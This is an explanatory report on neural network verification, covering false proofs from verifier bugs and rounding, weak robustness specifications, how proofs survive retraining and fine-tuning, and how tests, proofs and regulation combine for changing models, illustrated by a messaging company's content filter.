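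On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties when they split on ReLUs. Both tools computed bounds with the same software library, which treated two settings of a certain type of layer as equal and gave wrong bounds when they differed. The library's developers have fixed the error, but it shows that agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence, just as it is between classifiers trained by the same recipe. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

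The competition has since included tasks with planted answers. In the set that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes, every property was false. Any reported proof is therefore an error, but a developer who knows this can avoid such errors by making the tool never report a proof. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary tasks for this reason. The 100 networks made from logic problems are better in this respect because only half of them have a counterexample.

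Most competition tasks still have no known answer, so the organisers rely on counterexamples to expose false proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool in 2026 lost 150 points for each wrong answer, as many as it earned for 15 correct ones. Tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, and five of the 13 tools, including the AI-written Vibecheck, received none. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, received 955 penalties, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out.

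The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample, given that computers round numbers. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, a network that computes 1.00005 − x has a positive output for every x from 0 to 1, because its lowest output there is 0.00005. One tool could prove this, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, another could submit x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, which is outside the original range and gives a negative output.

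In 2026, a counterexample's input and output therefore both had to meet the original specification exactly. The organisers computed the output by running the network in a fixed software environment. If the input was exact but the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but a different software version might still reverse them.

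### Three repairs and what they cost

One repair is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's own certifier requires

gap > L × ε + E,

where E is a proven limit on how much rounding can change the gap anywhere in the region. In the earlier example, the right-hand side was 1.5 without E. If E is 0.1, the gap of 2 is still large enough, but if E is 0.6, the proof is lost.

This reduced the share of test images that were correctly classified and provably robust by at most 1.2 percentage points on four of five sets of images, once Murray had tightened E with measurements from a more precise run. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, the share fell from 36.0% to 27.5%. For GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, the share on CIFAR-10 fell much further, from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray included only part of the rounding error in that comparison.

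These figures are for 32-bit networks. With 64 bits, neither tool lost any proofs, but the weights take twice the memory. With 16 bits, neither could prove anything, which is a serious limitation because many large networks now run at 16 bits or fewer. Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

Software verifiers already model rounding and can check the program's code directly, but roughly one in five of their verdicts was false when Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 problems with known answers. The problems involved networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers got 11% right and 3% wrong and didn't settle the rest.

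A second repair is to keep the environment in which the network runs constant. If the chip, the software and the order of operations never change, a verifier can follow the network's exact steps and round its bounds outwards at each one. Szász and colleagues think that practical soundness will need strong assumptions of this kind. *TAO* (2025) notes that removing the variation appreciably slows the network and adds engineering work. The proof also no longer applies if the company moves its filter to a new chip or updates a library. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarsely spaced values, so that rounding removes all the small errors, but such networks are harder to train well.

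The third repair deals with bugs in the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much smaller program to check. Suppose that in one branch of the search, a counterexample would need x ≥ 0.6, y ≥ 0.6 and x + y ≤ 1. The verifier records that adding the first two conditions gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to redo the addition and confirm that the branches cover every case. Researchers have built such a checker for Marabou and proved the checker correct.

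Proof logs can be very long because verifiers record many intermediate results that they end up not needing. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes these afterwards, which made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30–88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead proves the result for a simplified network, then proves that it carries over to the original. The competition's organisers hope to require proof logs eventually. A log could have exposed the bug in the shared library, but not the networks that Szász and colleagues made, because the checker also works with the ideal formula.

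### When the property is the wrong one

Even a perfect verifier running on a perfect computer proves only the property that someone specified. For images, that property is usually local robustness, which stands in for the requirement that pictures of the same object get the same label. It is a poor substitute, because neither property guarantees the other. For example, if a photograph of a striped shirt shifts sideways by one stripe, many pixels change from black to white. The new picture still shows the same shirt, but it lies far outside any region that a verifier could handle, so the proof doesn't cover it.

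The region a proof covers also contains many images that no camera will ever take. With ε = 0.03, the region around a single MNIST digit contains more than 10^700 different images, nearly all of them the original covered in faint random speckle. A proof about these images is useful if an attacker can choose the pixels. For a scanner that reads postcodes, a proof about thick pens and slanted handwriting would be more useful.

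Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the problem to the lack of a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Specifications therefore use small regions around known examples, and even these can be written incorrectly. Robustness for one small image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the format that verifiers read, and until this year that format had no properly defined grammar.

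Some images within the region look like a different object. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten 0 that could pass for a 6. After a slight change, the network classifies it as a 6 and the verifier reports a counterexample, which the paper calls a false positive because a person might also read the image as a 6.

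To measure how common false positives are, they ran α,β-CROWN on about 1,000 images for each network and had other classifiers (nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10) vote on every counterexample. A counterexample counted as a false positive if about 30% of these classifiers agreed with the network's new label. They then checked the votes by hand for one network of each kind. They counted 79 false positives among 695 MNIST counterexamples (11%) and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10 (6%). The paper gives the MNIST rate as 12.86%, which doesn't match those counts.

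The vote was a poor substitute for human judgement. It identified only 35 of the 79 false positives on MNIST, and it wrongly labelled 13 real errors as false positives.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a more lenient property, which allows the network to output any label that the voting classifiers accept for the original image. False positives fell to about 3%, but the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307. They conclude that ordinary robustness checks can be too strict for a trustworthy network to pass. That may be true of some networks, but this one still had 660 genuine counterexamples. The new property also relies on labels from other neural networks, which may make the same mistakes as the one being checked.

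The mismatch is worse for text. Suppose the specification requires a filter to classify every known threat as harmful even after up to two letters change, and one of the threats is "I left a bomb in your bag". Changing one letter gives "I left a comb in your bag", so a filter that correctly lets this message through violates the specification. The company could exclude this message by hand, but it can't list every harmless message within two letters of a threat.

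### Tasks with good specifications

The collision-avoidance networks for aircraft have much better specifications. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and outputs one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the system wrote the properties. One of them is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. This property covers a range of distances and speeds that pilots could meet, and an expert can judge whether it is right. However, it doesn't specify which way the aircraft should turn, and it assumes that the measurements are correct.

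This is possible because each input, unlike a pixel, has a meaning of its own. The same is true of several other tasks in the competition. When a network predicts where a record sits in a database, anyone can look up the right answer, so the specification can limit the network's error directly. For networks that manage a power grid, the rule comes from physics, since the power flowing into each point must balance the power flowing out. These networks predict numbers instead of classes, but some classifiers could have similar rules.

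The messaging company could write such a rule for part of its filter. If one input to the classifier counts links to known scam sites, then raising that count while the other inputs stay the same should never change the label from harmful to harmless. This rule compares two runs of the same network, which the verifiers' input format could not express before its 2026 version. The rule doesn't cover threats of violence, but the company can state it exactly, and a counterexample would almost certainly be a real fault.

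## Does a proof survive retraining or fine-tuning?

A proof about a network uses the network's weights, so it stops applying as soon as an update changes them, though the property itself may still be true. Take a filter with a single neuron, which computes

score = ReLU(wx) − 1

and labels a message harmful if the score is above zero. With w = 2, the lowest score for any x between 0.8 and 1.2 is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which proves that the filter labels all these inputs harmful. If fine-tuning lowers w to 1.5, the lowest score is 0.2, so the property still holds. If it lowers w to 1.2, the lowest score is −0.04 and the property is false. A verifier that works out the limit in advance, w = 1.25, has a proof for every update that keeps w above it.

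In a real network, millions of weights can change at once, and how much of an old proof is still useful depends mostly on how much they change. Fine-tuning usually changes them a little. Retraining with a new seed produces completely different weights, so the company has to verify the new filter from scratch and may not get the same result.

### Ten seeds, ten very different results

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They used α,β-CROWN to try to prove local robustness for the same 100 test images on every network. The networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. But at ε = 0.007, the share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best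 and worst networks were 83 points apart.

They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The last column of the table gives the largest spread to expect from chance if all ten networks were equally robust. It comes from the formula Jordan used for test-set noise.

| Images | ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation, in points | Most that chance would explain |
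|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 |

The MNIST networks clearly differ. The evidence from Mars is much weaker because, with only ten networks, a standard deviation of 6 points is hard to distinguish from one of 5. Only the result at ε = 0.0009 stands out.

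Even the MNIST result may look more dramatic than it is. The average share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to ε, so two networks could be 30 points apart because one withstands changes of 0.007 and the other withstands changes of 0.008. Le and Cao also gave the verifier five minutes per image and counted a timeout as unproved, so a robust network that is hard to analyse gets the same result as one with real counterexamples. They stopped every run at the same accuracy, which partly explains the tiny spread in accuracy. Some runs may also have trained for longer than others, which could affect robustness.

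Le and Cao compare the spread between seeds with the gains in certified robustness, of 2.04 to 9.85 points, that 11 papers report without confidence intervals. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing. But those papers study methods designed to make networks more robust or easier to certify, while Le and Cao used ordinary training. The spread may be smaller with those methods, and researchers should check by training each method with several seeds.

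### Can the company pick the most provable filter?

If the number of proofs varies this much, the company could train ten filters from different seeds and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation. They add that a large gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task.

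These objections don't affect the proofs. A proof that a filter catches every two-letter misspelling of a particular threat is just as valid if the company trained a thousand filters to get that proof. If the company cares only about its 500 known threats, it should pick the filter with the most proofs.

The objections do matter when the company uses the proved share to predict how the filter will do on other threats. Suppose the verifier could prove robustness for 60% of all threats on each of the ten filters, and the company tries 100 threats per filter. The proved shares will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the highest of the ten will typically be 67% or 68%. The company can correct this by running the verifier again on only the chosen filter, with threats that weren't used to choose it.

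Le and Cao tested whether a good result carries over to other images by splitting the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.966. Unlike Jordan's lucky seeds, the networks that did well really were better, so choosing among them was worthwhile. On the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao take this as a sign that the best seed may not stay the best, but ten networks are too few to tell. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, and chance differences between halves of only 50 images also lower the correlation.

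A good seed picked this month doesn't help if the company retrains on new data next month. The company would have to train and verify ten more filters.

### Reusing the old search

After fine-tuning, a verifier can often save time by using the old proof as a guide. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) do this by keeping the branch-and-bound tree of cases from the old proof.

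The worked example for IVAN, a tool for verifying updated networks, uses a network with four ReLUs. Proving the property for the original network takes nine bound calculations, four for parts of the problem that the verifier then has to split and five for the final parts. Verifying the updated network from scratch would take nine more. IVAN starts with the five final parts instead. Together these cover every possible input, so the proof is complete if all five bounds are good enough. If one is not, IVAN splits that part further.

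IVAN also drops splits that hardly improved the bounds last time. In the example, removing one such split reduces the work to three calculations.

The result is a full proof about the new weights. The verifier uses the old tree only to choose where to split, so a bad choice slows verification but cannot produce a false proof.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Properties that were already easy to prove took slightly longer, because storing the tree added overhead.

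The advantage shrinks as the weights change more. When the researchers changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks. They say that a 2% change to every weight is larger than the overall change from fine-tuning, but they give no measurement and did not test a fine-tuned network. The method probably wouldn't help after retraining with a new seed, since the same ReLU can have a different function in each network.

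Other records of an old search are harder to carry over. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves impossible combinations of "on" and "off" ReLUs so that later searches can skip them, but those searches check different properties of one fixed network. An update to the network can make such a combination possible. For example, if one ReLU is on only when x < 0 and another only when x > 0.5, they can't both be on. If an update moves the second threshold to −0.1, both are on at x = −0.05. A verifier that still skipped this combination could report a false proof.

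### Sharing parts of a proof

Verifiers can also save intermediate results for reuse. After proving a property, the tool takes the range of values at a middle layer and widens it as far as it can while the remaining layers still provably give the right label. This widened range is called a template. If the values at that layer in a later proof fall inside the template, the tool can stop there because it has already proved the rest.

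Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the benefit of proof sharing depends heavily on the network's training. For each image, they posed many verification questions that allowed different sets of pixels to change. For one MNIST network trained to resist altered patches, an earlier template method settled 87% of the questions early and nearly doubled the speed of verification. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it settled none, and the time spent checking templates made verification about 10% slower.

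They attribute this to different questions leaving different ReLUs undecided. A template that covers all the questions must leave all of those ReLUs undecided at once, which makes the bounds too loose for a proof. Their own tool first tries 200 sample questions and skips templates if templates are unlikely to help. On average, it was only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

All these questions were about one fixed network, but a template could also survive an update if the layers after it stay the same. However, developers who fine-tune only part of a network usually change the last layer, which every template depends on. In that case, the verifier can still reuse the ranges it computed for the unchanged layers, because those ranges are still correct.

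Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, tried reusing parts of an earlier verification on a small network that predicts how a person will move. They updated only its last layer as the network learned from new data. Verifying each new version took 11.4 seconds from scratch and 3.9 seconds when they reused the old branches. When they also reused the ranges for the unchanged layers, it took less than half a second.

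### Proving a property for a range of weights

The methods so far still need some new work after each update. If a proof covers a range of weights, the company only has to check that the new weights lie within it.

Wei and Liu replace each weight with an interval. In their example, a weight of 2 becomes the interval from 1.9 to 2.1, so an update to 2.1 needs no new proof. The verifier then pushes intervals through the network as usual, but with both weights and inputs varying. For the single neuron at the start of this section, letting w vary from 1.3 to 2.7 gives a lowest score of 1.3 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.04, which is still enough for the proof to hold.

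They tested this on the movement network while all its layers changed. The table shows the average time per update and the share of the input region that the verifier covered.

| Method | Time per update | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| Reuse the old branches | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| Reuse the branches and allow a range of weights | 0.43 s | 93.14% |

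The largest weight change in one training step was about 0.0005, and Wei and Liu used narrow intervals with a range of five times that. Once the weights leave the intervals, the verifier has to build new intervals, which it can do in the background. Wider intervals need replacing less often but give looser bounds.

With many weights, the safe range for each one can be tiny. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its lowest score is again 0.6. If every weight can move by δ, the score can fall by as much as 1,000δ, so the proof only covers changes smaller than 0.0006, which is barely one step of the size Wei and Liu measured. The property may hold for much longer than the proof guarantees, because an update rarely pushes every weight in the harmful direction. If the directions were random, changing every weight by 0.0006 would typically shift the score by at most 0.02.

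Intervals also lose track of how changes are related, just as they do when only the inputs vary. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, use star sets, which keep this information. A star set contains all the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

that satisfy a list of linear limits on the α's. The point c is the original value, each α stands for one uncertain quantity, such as the change in one weight, and the matching v gives its effect. The same α appears wherever that change matters, so opposite effects can cancel.

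The tool analysed an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers. It proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their correct label when every weight in one layer could move by 0.2% of that layer's range of weights. An earlier method proved this for 13. The other 31 images are undecided and may well be safe. The number of α's grows with the number of changing weights, so the tool becomes slow for wide layers or for several layers at once.

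### How far does fine-tuning move the weights?

Tumlin and colleagues chose 0.2% because it matches the error from rounding weights to 8 bits. Fine-tuning can easily change weights by more than that. If a layer's weights run from −0.2 to 0.2, the proof covers changes of up to 0.0008 in each weight, which is less than twice the largest step that Wei and Liu measured.

Fine-tuning a language model takes smaller steps. A common learning rate for BERT is 0.00002, and the Adam algorithm usually moves each weight by at most about that much per step. At that rate, 40 steps in the same direction would reach the 0.0008 limit, and fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Weights don't keep moving in one direction, so their total change is usually much smaller than the sum of the steps. However, fine-tuning normally changes many layers, and the test changed only one. Current methods therefore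 seem able to cover rounding and short updates, but probably not an ordinary fine-tuning run on a whole network.

Updates to the last layer alone are easier to cover. Ugare and colleagues prove that an old proof still holds if

‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖C‖ η),

where E lists the changes to the last layer's weights and ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The margin m is how far the proved lower bound lies above zero, η is the largest possible length of the list of numbers entering the last layer, and C says how the property combines the scores. For "the harmful score is higher than the harmless one", C is (1, −1), which has length √2.

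If m is 0.5 and η is 10, ‖E‖ can be up to 0.035. With two classes and 256 units in the layer before, there are 512 weights, so each could move by about 0.0016, or 80 steps of 0.00002 in one direction. A proof with a larger margin would allow larger changes, so the company has a reason to record each proof's margin as well as whether it succeeded.

### Keeping an update inside a safe region

A developer can also make sure that fine-tuning never leaves the range. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) first search for a large box of weights around the current model in which accuracy on the old task provably stays above a chosen minimum. The search enlarges the box and shrinks it again when the bound on accuracy gets too low. Fine-tuning can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the developer moves any weight that leaves the box back to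 the nearest edge. If there are several old tasks, the weights must stay inside every task's box.

One experiment closely resembles the message filter. Five existing language models turned comments into lists of numbers, which a single trainable layer used to classify the comments as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one collection of comments, computed the safe box, and fine-tuned the layer on each of five other collections. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original comments in every case, but it sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new ones.

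The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In a test where a network learned to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time, accuracy on the second set of digits was only 20% when the researchers chose the box without using any data from that set. It rose to 73% when they used some of the new data to decide which weights to leave free, though results still varied widely between seeds. The company would therefore be better off computing the box after it has collected some of next month's messages.

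The guarantee also has a statistical part, because the company can measure accuracy only on a sample. Suppose the failure rate on 10,000 held-out messages is provably at most 2% anywhere in the box. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then at most

2% + √(ln(20) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 3.2%

for every model in the box. This requires messages that played no part in shaping the box, for the same reason that the company needs fresh threats after choosing a seed.

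An average can also hide the failures that matter most. The company could compute a separate box for threats of violence, but the test set contains only 20 of them. The statistical allowance would then be 27 points instead of 1.2, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

In deep networks, the interval bounds become so loose that the early layers are practically frozen. The bound is pessimistic even for a single layer, because it is calculated as if each message could have its own worst set of weights from the box, while a real filter uses one set for all messages. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the same method to systems that learn by trial and error, also says that loose bounds in deep networks limit the size of the safe region.

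If a supplier does the fine-tuning and keeps the weights secret, the company can't check that they stayed inside the box. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could help. For example, the supplier can prove that the total size of an update stayed within a limit without revealing the weights. This doesn't show how the model behaves, but if the company already had a proof about its behaviour that covered every update within that limit, the two together would show that the behaviour proof applies to the updated model.

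### Certifying the training run

Some researchers limit how much the training data can change, rather than how much the weights can change, and prove that the resulting classifier will still give the same answer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this as a growing field whose guarantees cover specific kinds of data tampering.

Sosnin and colleagues track the range of values each weight could take during training. Suppose each step uses 100 examples, and the developer limits the gradient from any one example to between −1 and 1. Altering one example can change the average gradient by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, that shifts a weight by at most 0.0002. After 1,000 steps with one altered example in each, the total shift is at most 0.2. The neuron at the start of this section would end with w between 1.8 and 2.2, well above the limit of 1.25, so the property would still hold.

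This sum is too optimistic, because a changed weight also changes the gradients of all the other examples in later steps. A sound calculation has to include that effect, so the range grows faster, and over a long training run it can become too wide to prove anything. The calculation also assumes the same starting weights and data order, so it doesn't cover a new seed.

Another approach, which Wang, Levine and Feizi have refined, uses voting. In its basic form, a fixed rule divides the training messages into, say, 50 groups, and the company trains one classifier on each. If 40 classifiers label a new message harmful and 10 label it harmless, the answer is "harmful". Adding or removing one training message affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Fourteen such changes could reduce the result to 26 against 24, but they can't reverse it. This guarantee doesn't depend on analysing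 the networks' weights, so it works for networks of any size.

However, the other 49 classifiers must stay exactly the same. Even a difference in rounding can produce a different network, so the company should keep their stored weights and retrain only the classifier for the affected group. Each classifier also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. The guarantee is useful if an attacker might slip a few false reports into the training data, but a monthly update with thousands of new messages would change all 50 groups.

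## How can tests and proofs be combined for a model that keeps changing?

To combine a proof with test results, the messaging company first has to decide how far it trusts the proof.

Take the rule that adding a link to a known scam site should never change a message's label from harmful to harmless. Suppose a verifier has proved this for the classifier inside the current filter. Rounding, a bug in the verifier or a mistake in the code that counts links could still make the running program break the rule, so the company puts the probability that it never does at 90%. It then takes 10,000 messages that the filter labels harmful, adds a scam link to each and runs them through the real program. None of the labels changes. (These tests need no human labels, because the company only compares the program's outputs before and after.)

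### Adding tests to a proof

Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the program never fails in this way. If it can fail, it does so at some unknown rate q. A flawless program always passes n tests, while a flawed one passes them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure rate after n clean tests is

(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

Because q is unknown, conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the highest expected failure rate. A large q would almost certainly have caused failures in the tests, and a tiny one adds little to the failure rate, so the worst value lies in between. With θ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, it is about 1 in 10,000. At that value, the clean tests lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4%, and the expected failure rate is at most about 4 in a million. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) prove in *Software fault-freeness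 and reliability predictions* that no mixture of possible values of q gives a higher expected failure rate than the single worst value.

If we used only the tests and assumed beforehand that every failure rate was equally likely, the expected rate would be about 1 in 10,000, or 25 times higher. The limit depends heavily on θ, rising to 28 in a million for θ = 0.5 and 110 in a million for θ = 0.1. For a given θ, it is inversely proportional to the number of tests, which need only computing time. A million tests would lower the limit to about 4 in 100 million.

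The figure of 4 in a million averages two very different cases. The program most likely never breaks the rule, but there is a 4% chance that it breaks it about once in 10,000 times.

Strigini and Povyakalo use the same reasoning to predict future reliability, taking the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failure. With θ = 0.5, the chance of another year without failure is at least 80%, whereas testing alone would support only an even chance. But as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the worst q for one question is not the worst for another. An assumption that looks pessimistic can even produce overconfidence. If the company assumed that a flawed program would fail every time, a single test without failure would remove all doubt.

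### Where could θ come from?

The filter has already made errors in testing, so θ is zero for its whole job, and the method can only work for a narrower kind of failure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) intend such claims for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and few learned classifiers are that simple. A proof can make the claim plausible for the scam-link rule, but not for blocked calls for help, because they have no exact specification.

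Even with a proof, the 90% figure is a judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on the record of similar products from the same process, or on how many faults the verification step usually catches. They acknowledge that few organisations have such data. A company could start collecting it by recording how often a proved property later failed in the running program.

An assessor who can't justify giving a classifier any chance of being perfect can instead state a belief that its failure rate is very low. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assume that a self-driving car's classifier is imperfect, partly because even the best pedestrian detectors have kept making errors on standard tests. Their assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is below a very low target. They show that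 if the assessor has some doubt that successive results are independent, confidence at first rises with the number of failure-free runs but eventually falls, because a very long series of them may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

After an update, the old proof no longer applies to the new weights. The old test results can't support a reliability claim either, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind such a claim to come from the same version of the software. The company can rerun the verifier and the automatic tests within hours, which restores the claim about scam links. Tests that need human labels are expensive to repeat, so the company would like to reuse their old results.

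To do so, it needs a reason to think that the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much this belief is worth. If the old version's failure rate is p, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new version's is no higher, the expected failure rate before any new tests is at most

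cp + (1 − c),

because in the remaining cases the new version might fail every time. With p = 1% and c = 90%, that is 10.9%.

Even certainty that a new version is no worse than the old one does not justify keeping the same beliefs about its reliability. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old program failed on half its uses and a 90% chance that it never failed. Twenty tests without a failure would practically rule out the bad case. Now suppose an update reduces the failure rate in the bad case to one in 10,000 uses. The new program is at least as good in both cases, but after twenty tests without a failure, the chance of the bad case would still be almost 10%.

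Old evidence can be worth little, as two examples about self-driving cars show. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is safer, but the new version still needs more than 69 million miles of its own. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an example where 1,000 clean scenarios from winter driving replace only about 120 in summer, even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The software stays the same in that example, and they leave software updates to future work.

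### How long must the next test be?

If a test fails, θ drops to zero because the program has now failed, and the company has to repair it and test again. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) asked how long the new test should be, after one of them had helped assess a nuclear reactor's protection system. The requirement for that system was 99% confidence that it failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If every failure rate is equally likely before testing, this takes 4,602 tests without a failure.

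Repeating the same test after each change is unreliable, because a program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time. An owner who keeps making useless repairs and repeating the test will therefore eventually get a pass.

Littlewood and Wright keep the failure in the record instead. With one failure, the system needs 6,635 tests in total to meet the same requirement. If the failure came late in the first test, however, the second test can be shorter than the first. They consider this too lenient and prefer a requirement about future use, such as an 82% chance of getting through the next 1,000 demands without a failure. With one failure among the n tests, the formula given earlier for the chance of m more successes, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), becomes

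n(n + 1) / ((n + m)(n + m + 1)),

which is roughly the square of the earlier figure. Getting back to 82% takes 9,681 tests in total, about twice as many as before.

| First failure at test | Further clean tests, for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Further clean tests, for an 82% chance of no failure in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

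Neither rule accounts for a repair that makes the program worse. Littlewood points out that the damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that earlier test results contain no information about the latest repair.

This matters more for a classifier, because retraining is closer to building a new system than to repairing the old one. A programmer who fixes ordinary code usually changes a few lines and can check what depends on them. Retraining with a new seed changes every weight, and even fine-tuning on the failed messages can cause errors on unrelated ones. The old filter's clean tests should therefore not count towards the new one, but its failure should, because the new filter comes from much the same training procedure and data. In the table, this means treating the failure as if it had come on the first test, so the new filter would need 9,680 clean tests.

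A rule outside the network can repair a failure. Suppose the filter blocked a call for help that contained a helpline's number. The company could send every message with that number to a human reviewer. The weights would stay the same, so the old tests would remain valid for all other messages.

The company should also record whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a driving classifier makes one error after about 900 billion clean results. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred needs roughly 10 billion more clean results to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows which kind it was needs about 10 trillion more. If good classifiers might never make that kind of error, no number of clean results is enough, because the error could mean that this classifier is a bad one. An assessor whose records don't distinguish the two kinds should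 do the calculation for each and use the worse answer.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some updates approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to devices that use AI. The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application. Some changes still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

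The FDA thus approves a procedure for producing later versions before they exist. This is a sensible way to handle the claim about the next version, but the plan's value depends on the tests in it. A plan that required only better average accuracy would have allowed the update that made the message filter miss half of all threats of violence.

Other rules compare the new system with the old. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a new device must be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues observe that nobody seemed to have defined such requirements in statistical terms.

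Aviation rules set a target for the finished system. A 1985 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Strigini and Povyakalo discuss, requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Engineers usually express this as the limit discussed earlier, one failure in a billion flight hours. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence in flawless software would meet the requirement as worded, but would still be unacceptable if the software failed on one flight in a hundred in the other 10% of cases. They therefore want test evidence as well, which would only have to show that the failure rate is modest.

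The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, groups it with two other recent documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for cars and ISO/IEC 5469, all of which recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. In the workflow the paper recommends, a safety engineer first states what must not happen. A control engineer turns this into limits on measurable quantities, and a formal methods specialist translates the limits into a property that a verifier can read. They usually have to repeat these steps several times before the property is right. The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, does not yet cover neural networks.

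### A cooling tower at CERN

CERN has tried verification on a neural network for controlling a cooling tower. The network imitates a slower controller that calculates the best settings from a model of the plant. It outputs settings instead of classes, but engineers can verify it with the same tools.

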